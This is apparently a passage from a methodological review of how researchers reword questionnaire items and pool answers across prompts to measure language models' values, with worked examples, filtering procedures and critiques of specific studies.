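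A model that writes many paraphrases of one item may repeat the same phrases. In *When Respondents Are Scarce*, Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026) had a model write 30 versions of every item in three questionnaires, and banned each questionnaire's stock phrases to prevent this repetition. The ban produces more variety, but it could also broaden an item if the stock phrase had limited it to a particular place or period.

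Synonym substitution swaps individual words within a sentence. A sentence with five replaceable words and five synonyms for each has $6^5 = 7{,}776$ versions, counting the original words. But they all share one structure, and a synonym that works in one sentence may not work in another. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* includes a variant that passed its filters, "Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views." People can guess the meaning, but "elect" is an odd replacement for "select". A more serious problem is that a small substitution in a value item can change the claim. Replacing "should" with "must" makes it stronger, and replacing "customs" with "rituals" makes it narrower.

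Changing the sentence structure keeps most of the vocabulary, but it can alter who has the duty or whom the statement judges. "The customs that parents teach should be kept" leaves out who should keep them, so the duty could also fall on schools or governments. "People who drop their parents' customs are in the wrong" condemns people, and someone could endorse the original statement without going that far.

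Translating an item into another language and back can change its meaning, because a word often covers more or less than its English counterpart. The Spanish word *costumbres* means both customs and habits, so the tradition item can come back from Spanish as "People should keep the habits their parents taught them." Researchers have translated the whole Political Compass this way. The method produces phrasings that an English writer would not think of, but some of them are new because the translation lost a distinction.

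| Change | Version of the tradition item | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | "People must keep the customs their parents taught them." | Synonyms |
| Scope | "People should keep the habits their parents taught them." | Translation and synonyms |
| Negation | "People should not have to give up the customs their parents taught them." | New sentence structure |
| Who is judged | "Parents should teach their children to keep the family's customs." | Free paraphrase by a model |
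| Fit with the options | "Which of your parents' customs should people keep?" | A model that has not seen the options |

The change of meaning in the negated version is perhaps the easiest to miss. That version defends people's freedom to keep their customs, which someone with no attachment to tradition could support as strongly as a traditionalist could.

### Human readers

An expert reader compares each rewording with a written definition of the construct. The reader can test whether the meaning has changed by imagining a person who could agree with one sentence and disagree with the other without contradiction. For example, someone who thinks that customs are worth keeping but that nobody is obliged to keep them could agree that people "should" keep customs and disagree that they "must". The test works for changes of strength, scope and construct. However, experts know what the item is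 supposed to measure and may read that meaning into a loosely worded sentence.

Hiding the intended answer from the reader reduces this problem. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, tested their personality questionnaire, TRAIT, in this way. TRAIT has 8,000 multiple-choice questions, each with two options that should indicate a high level of a trait and two that should indicate a low level. Two psychology professionals guessed the level from the text in a sample of 200 items and were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This tested the scoring rather than paraphrases, but the same method would work for paraphrases. A researcher could mix rewordings about tradition, obedience and religion, remove the labels and ask readers which construct each one measures. If readers assign a tradition rewording to obedience, its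 meaning has probably changed.

Experts rarely have time to read a whole bank. If each item has 100 rewordings, as in one published bank, forty items would require about 4,000 comparisons. Checking a random sample can put an upper limit on the estimated error rate, but it doesn't find the errors outside the sample. If an expert reads 100 randomly chosen rewordings and finds no faults, up to 3% of the bank could still be faulty, because a bank with 3% faults would give a sample with no faults about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). The faults may also cluster in a few items, where they would have a large effect on the score.

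When several people judge each pair of sentences independently, they can catch ambiguities that a single expert misses, but this depends on the question they are asked. Raters asked how similar two sentences are will give a high rating to a pair that differs only in "customs" and "habits". They are more likely to notice the difference if asked whether someone could agree with one sentence and disagree with the other. Averaging the ratings can hide a change that only one of five raters noticed, even though that rater may have found a second reading that a language model could also adopt. Raters from one country may also overlook connotations that matter elsewhere. A more demanding test is to have people answer the reworded items themselves, but the researcher then has to collect answers as well as compare the texts.

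### Entailment and similarity

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers can have a language model or a specially trained classifier judge this, and a rewording passes the two-way check if it and the original entail each other. If the original says that people "should" keep the customs their parents taught them, checking only whether the rewording entails the original would accept "People must keep the customs their parents taught them", because "must" in this strong sense implies "should". The two-way check rejects this rewording because "should" does not imply "must". Two-way entailment is therefore well suited to detecting changes of strength, scope and negation.

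Its main limitation is that logically equivalent sentences can still differ in tone. For example, "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". The check also doesn't apply naturally to a statement that has been reworded as a question, because a question is neither true nor false. Finally, the check depends on the judge's accuracy, and a judge that treats "habits" and "customs" as synonyms will accept the translated sentence in both directions.

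Embedding similarity is cheaper. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with related content tend to have similar lists. Researchers compare the embeddings $u$ and $v$ of two sentences by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Requiring a minimum cosine removes paraphrases that are off topic, but not necessarily those that change the meaning. A statement and its negation share a topic and nearly all their words, so their cosine can be high, while a faithful rewording in unfamiliar vocabulary may have a lower one. Cosines from different models are also not on a common scale, so a threshold taken from another study may be too lax or too strict. A researcher can calibrate the threshold by computing the cosine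 between the original and versions that clearly differ in meaning, such as the negated statement and an obedience item. If these score above the threshold, the filter will not remove rewordings with such changes.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro to paraphrase TRAIT, aiming for new words with little change of meaning. They measured the change in wording by the share of distinct words that two texts have in common. They checked the meaning with BERTScore, which matches each word or word piece in one text with the most similar one in the other and combines the similarities. In a retrieval test, they used BERTScore to rank 100 questions about the same trait by their similarity to each paraphrased question. The original ranked first in 98.8% of cases and among the top five in 99.8%. For paraphrased answers, the original ranked first among the question's four options 98.3% of the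 time.

These figures are far above chance, which is 1% for the questions and 25% for the options. They rule out most gross errors, such as a paraphrase attached to the wrong item. However, the test could miss smaller changes of meaning because the questions describe very different situations. One is about how to make the most of a visit to a country fair. A paraphrase about how to avoid wasting time there would probably still match the original most closely, since few other questions mention a fair. A harder test would include near misses among the candidates, such as a stronger version, a negated version and a similar statement about obedience. The eight models that Lee and colleagues tested changed their answer between original and paraphrase on about a quarter of TRAIT's questions about the Big Five personality traits. The retrieval test cannot show how many of these changes came from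 small differences in meaning.

A language model can also replace the expert and name the construct that a sentence measures. Lee and colleagues tried this with a 300-item personality questionnaire written for humans. With ten worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 correctly identified whether an item indicated a high or low level of its trait in 98.3% of cases, but it chose the right trait out of five in only 56.3%. Current models may do better, and some of the items probably touch on more than one trait. Still, the gap suggests that models detect a reversed statement more reliably than a shift towards a neighboring construct.

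### Checking a whole set of constructs

The methods so far compare one rewording with one original, but Feng and colleagues compared entire constructs. They wanted to use the text of a questionnaire to predict which items people would answer alike, so that they would need fewer respondents. Their main questionnaire has 38 items on nine constructs and is about resource use in industrial parks, so it measures neither values nor language models.

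They computed the similarity of every pair of items and summarized how clearly the constructs stood apart:

$$\text{contrast} = \frac{\bar S_{\text{within}} - \bar S_{\text{between}}}{\mathrm{SD}(S)}$$

Here $\bar S_{\text{within}}$ is the mean similarity of items from the same construct, $\bar S_{\text{between}}$ is the mean for items from different constructs, and $\mathrm{SD}(S)$ is the standard deviation of all the similarities. Each item's embedding was then replaced by the average embedding of its 30 rewordings, and the contrast was computed again. As an invented example, suppose the mean similarity is 0.60 within constructs and 0.40 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The contrast is $(0.60 - 0.40)/0.10 = 2$. If rewording changes the means to 0.55 and 0.45 and the standard deviation stays the same, the contrast falls to 1, so 50% of it is retained.

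The industrial questionnaire retained 83.7% of its contrast overall, but the figure ranged from 23.9% for one construct to 135.1% for another. Two public surveys retained 107.1% and 126.6%. Feng and colleagues warn that a figure above 100% does not mean that a construct has become more valid. They think paraphrasing probably removed superficial wording that different constructs shared.

A low figure is also ambiguous. The rewordings of the construct with 23.9% may have drifted towards other constructs, or its original items may have looked alike mainly because they repeated the same phrases, in which case the rewordings removed a false resemblance. The second explanation is plausible because surface features such as shared words and length reproduced 82.9% of the questionnaire's original contrast without any information about meaning. The method is best used to choose which constructs a person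 should read first, and is less useful for finding a single bad rewording, since one bad one among 30 hardly changes the average embedding.

### Do the answer options still fit?

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* describes the most explicit procedure for making sure that the original options still answer a rewording. The researchers adapted it from an earlier method called CultureLLM, which showed the paraphrasing model only the question and filtered the results by similarity alone. The new version works as follows:

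1. GPT-5.6 Sol receives a survey question with its fixed options and writes paraphrases with different sentence structures. The prompt forbids it to rewrite or repeat the options.
2. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, computes embeddings of the original and the paraphrase. Paraphrases with a cosine below 0.80 drop out.
3. Qwen3-8B reads the paraphrase with the original options and says yes or no to the question of whether they make sense as answers.
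4. The researchers select up to five paraphrases per question. For four questions too few passed, so they wrote the missing ones themselves.
5. GPT-5.6 Sol supplies synonyms for the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the selected paraphrases, and substituting them gives further variants.
6. Variants with a cosine of at least 0.80 to their source paraphrase remain. The researchers rank these by similarity to the original question and keep up to 20.

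The option check in the third step catches errors that similarity misses. A question about *whether* people should keep customs and one about *which* customs they should keep are similar sentences, but they need different answer options. The check works best when the options are specific, such as a list of policies. It catches much less with an agree/disagree scale, because those options fit almost any statement. "Strongly agree" can answer "People should obey their parents" as well as it answers the tradition item. Items with such a scale therefore need a separate check that the rewording still measures the same construct.

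The last two steps are weaker than the others. The paper describes an option check for the paraphrases but not for the synonym variants, and the similarity filter compares each variant with its source paraphrase instead of the original. Two small departures can add up. A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so a variant could be 74 degrees from the original, which is a cosine of only

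$$2 \times 0.80^2 - 1 = 0.28.$$

Ranking the variants by similarity to the original makes this extreme case unlikely to be kept, but it also favors variants that differ little from the original. Since 20 of the 25 versions derive from the same five paraphrases, averaging over all 25 would be much less informative than averaging over 25 independent wordings.

However, the researchers used the rewordings as training examples to study how the mix of opinions in training data changes a model's preferences, and their main scores come from the original survey questions. In training, they paired every version with the answer that most members of a demographic group had given to the original, so a version whose meaning had drifted would have been a slightly inaccurate training example. In an ensemble for measuring values, the model's answer to that version would count directly toward the pooled score.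 The procedure is a sensible first filter for such an ensemble, but it has not been validated for that use.

### Four rewordings of one item

The table shows the results of these checks for four rewordings of the tradition item. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that a version shares with the original, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The cosines are invented, and the threshold is 0.80.

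| Rewording | Word overlap | Cosine | Do agree/disagree options fit? | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "People ought to keep up the customs they learned from their parents." | 0.40 | 0.93 | Yes | Yes, for most purposes |
| B: "Should people keep the customs their parents taught them?" | 1.00 | 0.95 | No | Yes, but it needs "yes" or "no" |
| C: "Everyone ought to carry on the traditions they grew up with at home." | 0.05 | 0.76 | Yes | Yes, for most purposes |
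| D: "People should keep the habits their parents taught them." | 0.80 | 0.94 | Yes | No |

Rewording A is acceptable, although a strict reader could object that people also learn customs from parents who never set out to teach them. B contains the same words as the original, so no measure of vocabulary would detect a problem, but the answer options do not fit the question. C shares only the word "the" with the original, so the similarity filter rejects it, even though a careful reader would probably accept it.

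D passes both the similarity filter and the option check, but it changes the meaning. Washing one's hands and saying thank you are habits that parents teach, so a person who sees no point in family ceremonies could still strongly agree with D. An expert applying the test would quickly think of such a person. Two-way entailment should also reject D if the judge distinguishes habits from customs.

Suppose a model answers 3 to the original, to A and to C, and 5 to D. The similarity filter and the option check keep the original, A and D, which gives a pooled score of 3.67. An expert keeps the original, A and C, which gives a score of 3. Both ensembles contain three versions, so a reader who saw only the method and the number of versions could not tell which score to trust.

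### Circumstances that the prompt leaves out

All these checks compare what the sentences state, but a model may also respond to what a sentence implies about the situation. Gui and Toubia (2023) showed this with prices in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They had GPT-4o mini act as a grocery shopper and decide whether to buy each of 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They meant to vary only the price. But when they asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had not mentioned, raising the price also raised its answers for the price at the last purchase, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired.

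The model's decisions were also implausible. About 1,000 people who took a similar survey bought less as prices rose, while the model's purchases first increased and then fell. Gui and Toubia point out that the model's associations are realistic, since a high price in a real shop often accompanies high prices elsewhere. But because of these associations, a researcher who compares two prices is also comparing two imagined shops.

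The objection also applies to rewordings, although their experiment changed the stated content and a good rewording keeps it. "One should uphold the customs of one's forebears" might suggest a formal speech or an old text, and "Folks should stick with what Mom and Dad taught them" might suggest an American talking to friends. If the model infers a different speaker, country or period from each, it may be answering about different customs. Very little information can change an answer. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asked models to choose between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. Adding one sentence that called the respondent a consumer lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheap flight from 0.915 to about 0.5.

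A researcher could look for such inferences by adapting Gui and Toubia's method. After each rewording, the model would fill in who is speaking, where and when, and the researcher would compare the results. Large differences would be a reason to examine the rewording, but they would not prove that the inferred details had affected the answer, because a model that has to name a country will name one even if the country had not influenced its answer.

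Removing the differences is harder. One way is to specify the circumstances in every version, for example by adding "in the country where you live". When Gui and Toubia gave their simulated shoppers demographic details, the results improved but the problem did not disappear. They also warn that details in a prompt can attract more attention than they would in real life. They prefer to tell the model about the design of the experiment, which improved the results for every model they tested. The equivalent for a value item would be to tell the model that the sentence is one of several wordings of the same statement. This might focus the model on what the wordings share, but it would also encourage the model to be consistent, which the researcher wanted to measure.

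Defenders of rewording can reply that exact equivalence is impossible, because the probability of each answer depends on the exact text of the prompt, including invisible characters. When Mohammadi inserted four invisible spaces after the flight question, the probability that the model Muse Glimmer would choose the cheap flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. If two versions counted as equivalent only when they had identical effects on a model, no rewording would qualify, and researchers could not test whether an attitude stays the same when the wording changes.

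This reply is right about exact equivalence, but rewordings still need to be equivalent for a stated purpose. If the construct is concern for tradition in general, the difference between "ought" and "should" probably doesn't matter, but a rewording that leads readers to infer religious law instead of family customs does. Mohammadi declares in advance which edits merely present the same question and which deliberately change the information, such as adding "only" before a price. For an item bank, the researcher would write down the permitted differences before any model answers. Readers can then dispute the rule without suspecting that the researcher chose it to suit the results.

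### Why the tested model must not choose the rewordings

A model's answers are a poor test of whether a rewording is faithful. A researcher might keep only the rewordings that get the same answer, because the model seems to interpret them the same way. The ensemble would then look reliable because the selection had removed the disagreement.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Take the standard deviation of 0.6 between wordings from the earlier example, assume that the deviations follow a normal distribution, and ignore run noise. Suppose that all the candidate rewordings are faithful, but the original happens to score 0.6 points above their average. A researcher keeps only those whose answers fall within 0.3 points of the answer to the original. About 24% of the candidates survive, and the results change as follows:

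| | All candidates | Selected candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between wordings | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Error of the mean with very many wordings | 0 | +0.55 |

Selection makes the answers look more than three times as consistent, but their mean keeps nearly all of the original wording's error. Writing more candidates doesn't help, because they are selected by the same rule. Selection also distorts comparisons between models, because a bank of rewordings that suits one model's answers will make that model look more consistent than others.

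Researchers who judge paraphrases by the tested models' answers can reason in a circle even if they don't discard any paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues counted how many different answers their models gave to each question as they added paraphrases one at a time. The number rose steadily, and did so again when they reversed the order. They took this as evidence that the paraphrases were varied but faithful. However, adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers, so the count would also have risen if the paraphrases had changed the questions. They also found that average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the last paraphrase. This suggests that the two were about equally difficult, but both could differ from the original in the same way. Lunardi and colleagues say that the paraphrases need further validation, including manual checks.

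A different answer also doesn't prove that a rewording has changed the question. Mohammadi's invisible spaces changed the answer without changing any words. Discarding every rewording that changes the answer would remove the sensitivity to wording that the experiment is supposed to measure.

Using a different model to select the rewordings is safer, though it is not fully independent of the model being studied if the two have similar training. In the procedure with the option check, Qwen3-8B filtered the paraphrases, and the researchers then trained three models, including a base version of Qwen3-8B. This overlap matters little for a training study, but a study that measures values would do better to use a filter from an unrelated model family.

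A researcher can still use the model's answers to find mistakes in the rewordings, as long as the answers only determine which ones people reread. The researcher would give readers every rewording that got an unusual answer, mixed with an equal number that got expected answers, without revealing which were which. The readers would apply the rule that the researcher fixed in advance. The study would then report how many rewordings they removed from each group, and the pooled score before and after the removals.

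## Studies that pool answers into one value score

Studies that combine several versions of a prompt into one value score have mostly varied the instruction, the form of the question and the order of the options rather than the wording of the items. Scherrer and colleagues (2023) used six forms of each question, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) applied the same average to newer models. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) averaged eight prompts for each value, and *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) averaged five versions of each task. *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) used the largest set, with 420 variations.

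| Study | Versions of each prompt | How the answers are combined | Models | Check on the versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherrer and colleagues | 3 question forms × 2 option orders | Mean probability of each action | 28 | Consistency between forms |
| Sauter and Schirmer | The same six | The same mean, compared between two scenarios | 22 | None for irrelevant changes |
| Wright and colleagues | 21 personas × 20 instructions | Regression of the test result on the persona | 6 | Effects of persona and answer format |
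| ValueCompass | 2 × 2 × 2 changes | Mean of the available ratings | 5 | Repeated runs of the same prompts |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 versions of the instructions | Mean | 10 | Spread between versions |

None of the main analyses tests whether the pooled score is closer to an outside standard than the score from a single prompt. Some studies measured how well the results from different versions agree, but all of them assumed that averaging improves the measurement.

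### Six forms of a moral question

MoralChoice, a survey by Scherrer and colleagues, has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better and 680 in which neither is. (The paper gives a total of 1,767, but they add up to 1,367.) In one clear scenario, a driver can either slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her end her life. GPT-4 drafted the clear scenarios, three annotators judged each one, and the researchers removed those that the majority found ambiguous.

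One question form asks which action the model would take and requires the letter A or B. Another requires the model to repeat the chosen action word for word. The last asks whether the model prefers one action to the other and requires a yes or no.

In the clear scenarios, most models gave a high pooled probability to the action that people preferred. The exceptions often involved sports or games, such as a basketball scenario in which at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred faking a foul to playing fairly. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but seven had a clear preference in most cases, with an average split of about 80/20. Four of these seven (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2) agreed closely, and all four preferred to refuse the mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that this agreement comes from training on human preferences.

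Question form mattered most for some of the smallest models. Six of them had unusually uncertain pooled answers in the clear scenarios. Three of the six, all from OpenAI, were fairly certain under each question form, but their answers changed with the form and the order of the actions. The other three, from Google and BigScience, an open research collaboration, were consistent across forms but uncertain under each one.

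Each model was about as consistent in the ambiguous scenarios as in the clear ones. If answers differed between forms because the moral question was hard, they should have differed more in the ambiguous scenarios. The result therefore suggests response-form bias. Balancing the order of the options cancels some of it.

Averaging over wordings to cancel a bias can still produce a misleading score. Suppose a model always chooses the better action when it has to give a letter or repeat the action, but always answers "yes" to the comparison. The better action gets a probability of 1 under five of the six forms and 0 under the other. The pooled probability is 0.83, with an entropy of 0.65. This looks like a moral preference held with some doubt, but the apparent doubt comes entirely from the model's habit of answering "yes" to the comparison.

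Sauter and Schirmer used the six forms to measure how much a model's judgment changes with the circumstances. They had GPT-4o write variations of 302 of the ambiguous scenarios. Some variations spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. Each model answered every scenario 60 times, ten times per form. The variations mostly raised the pooled probability of breaking the rule by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most models responded most strongly to the stated benefits. In a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, closeness to the victims had the largest effect, at about 12 points.

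Pooled scores are better for measuring such a change than for measuring a level. If a question form adds the same amount to the probability before and after the change, subtracting one score from the other removes that amount. This would also work with a single form, so additional forms help only when a form's effect depends on the scenario. Sauter and Schirmer make the stronger claim that the pooled measure is invariant to question form because it averages over the forms. But the average covers only six forms, and adding a seventh could change it.

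They acknowledge that they didn't include morally irrelevant changes as a control. In Mohammadi's experiment, four invisible spaces shifted one model's answer by 9 points, as much as many of the effects here. Such random shifts would largely cancel over more than a hundred scenarios, so they can't explain why nearly all the models moved in the same direction, but a general effect of longer descriptions could. Adding a morally neutral sentence of the same length to each scenario would test this.

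### When the versions ask different things

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright and colleagues kept the 62 propositions of the Political Compass in their original words and made 420 variations of the prompt by combining 20 instructions with 21 personas. The prompts tell the model to answer from the perspective of a person who is, for example, far left, upper class or 81 years old. Six models gave 156,240 responses in total.

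Wright and colleagues used regression to estimate how the persona in the prompt affected each model's position on the compass. Giving the persona a political orientation changed the position in almost every case, usually by a large amount. Gender and class also had significant effects for nearly all the models, but age and country had no significant effect. Mixtral, one of the larger models, could be on the far left or the far right depending on the persona.

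An average over all these prompts would describe a model playing characters that the researchers happened to choose. Only prompts with the same persona and answer format resemble rewordings of each other, and the multiple-choice format has ten of these for each persona. Wright and colleagues were therefore right to analyze the personas separately.

The effect of a persona depends on the model and the language, so subtracting a fixed amount for each persona would not correct for it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested five Argentine political personas in English, Spanish and French. Qwen-2.5 showed no clear differences between languages without a persona, but it did under four of the five personas. Mistral Large showed clear differences without a persona that did not appear under the personas.

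The models' free-text answers varied less in their arguments than in their positions. Wright and colleagues grouped similar sentences from about 70,000 open answers and found 584 recurring arguments. On propositions about social values, 32 of these arguments appeared under every political orientation. One was that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances. An average of agree/disagree answers would not show these shared arguments.

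ValueCompass also changes the question between prompts, but less obviously. Its eight prompts combine two versions of the scenario, two of the value statement with its options, and two of the answer requirements. In one version of the statement, the model rates a value directly, such as "Obedient: dutiful, meeting obligations", and in the other it judges a character who holds that value. Both methods come from research on people, which uses them in separate questionnaires, the Schwartz Value Survey and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. A person can like an obedient character without wanting to be obedient. Half the prompts behind each pooled score use each method, so the score is reproducible but mixes two questions.

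Huang and colleagues wanted versions that differed only in phrasing. They wrote a prompt for each task and had GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek each revise it to be clear and suitable for language models. For the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the revisions changed the instructions but not the 40 items. Using five models probably left the versions with less phrasing in common than if one model had written them all, but it also introduced differences in meaning. One version asks how closely each item matches the model's "personality" or "inclinations", another asks about its reasoning and decision-making, and a third tells it to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state.

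The answer scales differ too. "Somewhat like me" is a 4 in one version, whereas "Somewhat aligned with my approach" is a 3 in another. A model that chose "somewhat" for the same item in both would get different scores. Each version also presents all 40 items in one prompt, so the answer to one item can affect the next. Huang and colleagues ran every version ten times, with the items in a new random order each time, which spreads this effect over the items but does not remove it.

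### What the stability figures measure

To check stability, ValueCompass repeated each prompt ten times on part of the data, and the responses varied by less than 5%. This supports the decision to run each prompt only once, but it does not measure how much responses differ between the eight prompts.

Disagreement between prompts matters because ValueCompass converts the averages into "agree" or "disagree" before comparing the models with people. Suppose that, on its scale from −2 to 2, a model's rating is 1 under five prompts and −2 under three. The mean is −0.125, which counts as "disagree" if the cut-off is at the neutral point, even though the model agreed under most prompts. If one of the −2 ratings is missing, the mean of the remaining seven is 0.14, and the result changes to "agree".

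The main finding of ValueCompass is that models and people often disagree about values. The 112 participants frequently endorsed national security, for example, while the models largely rejected it. The five models' average F1 scores, which measure how well their classifications matched people's, ranged from 0.41 to 0.53 out of a maximum of 1. Some mismatches may come from averages close to the cut-off. To tell how many, a reader would need the spread across the eight prompts for each value.

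Huang and colleagues measured the spread between versions using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), averaged over the ten values in Schwartz's theory. The average was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for a set of 15,000 everyday decisions based on 3,000 Reddit posts in which people asked for advice. Each decision offers four actions that represent different values, and a value's score is the share of all decisions in which the model chose the action representing it. In two further tasks, the model had to pick the action that fitted a given value, either directly or while playing a person who held that value. The averages for these tasks were 1.8% and 1.7%.

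Huang and colleagues conclude that the decisions are highly stable across prompts, while the questionnaire is moderately sensitive to them. But the percentages are hard to compare because the coefficient of variation depends on where a scale starts. If the mean questionnaire rating is 4, a coefficient of 9.3% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.37. Numbering the same six answers from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6 would lower the mean to 3 and raise the coefficient to 12.4%.

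The number of questions also affects the comparison. The questionnaire averages four items per value, while each value is an option in 6,000 of the decisions. If a new prompt changed many decisions in both directions, the changes would nearly cancel out over 6,000 questions but not over four. The 2.5% therefore shows that the totals are stable, but individual answers could still vary considerably. A better comparison would report how often each model changed its answer to the same question.

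### Pooling the answers or screening the models

Pooling can include every model in a study, even those whose answers mostly follow the format of the prompt. Researchers can instead test the models for robustness first and exclude the ones that fail. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested 15 models in five languages, using 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that match voters with parties.

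Weeber and colleagues analyzed only the six models that passed at least half of the robustness tests on average: Phi-3.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R 35B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They drew 30 responses to each formulation and, after this screening, averaged the answers over all the formulations and templates. All six models except Llama leaned left on average, and there were few significant differences between languages.

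Screening changes which models a result describes. Suppose that nine of 15 models answer inconsistently and have a mean of 3 on a five-point scale from left to right, while the other six answer consistently and have a mean of 2. The mean is 2.6 for all the models tested and 2.0 for only those with reasonably stable answers. The screened mean is more appropriate for a claim about opinions, but it may not apply to a model that failed the screening. Both means weight their models equally, so neither describes the models that people use most.

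A model can fail half the tests in Weeber and colleagues' filter and still remain in the analysis, so their claim that the filter guarantees robust stances is too strong. The filter also applies to whole models, so a model that passes may still answer some statements inconsistently. A model that agrees with everything would pass any test that uses only faithful paraphrases, so the tests need reversed statements as well.

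When Scherrer and colleagues examined whether models agreed in the ambiguous scenarios, they also screened the models, including only those that were both consistent and certain. The close agreement between GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 is therefore a finding about selected models, although the survey covers all 28.

### Comparing the score with something outside the ensemble

A pooled score is reproducible, in that another researcher with the same model, prompts, weights and rule for missing answers should get nearly the same number. Researchers can therefore use it to follow changes over time. Sauter and Schirmer reused the six question forms, which let them compare their results with those from 2023. They found that newer models were more decisive and more likely to follow moral rules, though the comparison is only approximate because they used fewer than half of the original ambiguous scenarios.

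Testing whether the pooled score represents the model's values requires evidence from outside the ensemble. The annotators' judgments provide such evidence for the clear scenarios in MoralChoice. A researcher could check whether the pooled score matches the annotators' preferred action more often than each single form does. If it did, averaging would have removed some errors caused by format, at least where the right answer is obvious. The annotators gave no preferred action for the ambiguous scenarios, which are more interesting for a study of values.

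Huang and colleagues scored models' values from a questionnaire and from everyday decisions, averaging each score over five versions. On the questionnaire, the models consistently favored self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and nature) and benevolence over power, achievement and tradition. Averaging made each score more stable, but the correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and its everyday decisions still averaged only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the 47 people in the study. Hung found similarly weak agreement between instruments when measuring AI preferences.

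With only ten values, this correlation is very uncertain. Treating the values as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about −0.39 to 0.79 for a single correlation of 0.32. The ten models add little information because their decisions were almost identical.

The everyday decisions may not be a good measure of values either. In one example, a parent objects that their son's father wants to introduce the boy to his new partner without discussing it first. One option is to propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. Another is to remind the father of family traditions, which the post never mentions. A model may choose the meeting because it is better advice, so the choice is weak evidence of how much the model values tradition. The average decisions of models and people correlated at 0.99, which could come from shared values or from a shared sense of which advice is practical.

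*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models' votes on Swiss referendum proposals. Grok and Mistral voted no about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals. Averaged, these votes look centrist, but the paper interprets the pattern as aversion to change. A preference for the word "no" would produce the same votes. Paraphrasing the proposals would not separate these two explanations, because each paraphrase would still propose a change. Asking whether the current law should stay would separate them, because a model averse to change should answer yes.

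Weeber and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by changing the models. They trained two of the six on English party manifestos to make their views more left-wing or right-wing. The preferred answers in training included both agreement and disagreement, so that the models would learn political content and not just a habit of agreeing. The models' measured opinions then shifted almost uniformly in all five languages. The researchers also checked the trained models with open-ended political questions. This is good evidence that the score responds to political content, but it doesn't show that the score was correct before the training, because a score with a constant error would also shift.

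## Experiments that change the wording and measure how far answers move

The number of wordings to average over depends on how much the answers differ between them. Experiments that measured this seem to conflict. In one, a new introductory question moved models a long way across a political map. In another, large models answered paraphrases about as consistently as people did. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers changed, which models they chose and how they counted a change of answer.

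### Ten ways to introduce the same statement

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the Political Compass, a test with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place a respondent on an economic axis, from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and a social axis, from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

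The researchers kept the statements and options fixed and varied only the instruction that introduces them. They wrote ten templates, including "What is your opinion on the following proposition", "Give your verdict" and "How do you perceive", and set the temperature to zero. The table shows the two templates that the paper contrasts for each model.

| Model | Introductory question | Economic | Social |
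|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | How do you perceive ... | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | What is your perspective on ... | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | How do you perceive ... | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | State your opinion on ... | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under every template, but each model's two positions lie about 3 points apart. Röttger and colleagues note that this is more than the distance the questionnaire's website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. The comparison is striking partly because the website placed the two politicians close together.

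These pairs are extremes, and an average over all ten templates would vary much less. The range of ten random draws from a normal distribution is typically about three standard deviations. If GPT-3.5's range on the social axis was about 2.5 points, the standard deviation between templates was about 0.8, and the mean of ten has a standard error of about 0.26. That would estimate the model's position to within roughly half a point, provided the ten templates behave like independent draws from all introductions of this kind.

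Differences in meaning between the templates could explain some of the results, since a perception is not quite an opinion. Asking how the model "perceives" the statements gave the less libertarian position of the pair in both models, which fits this explanation. On the economic axis, however, the same verb gave the more left-wing position for Mistral and the less left-wing one for GPT-3.5, whereas a shared change of meaning would more naturally have moved both in the same direction.

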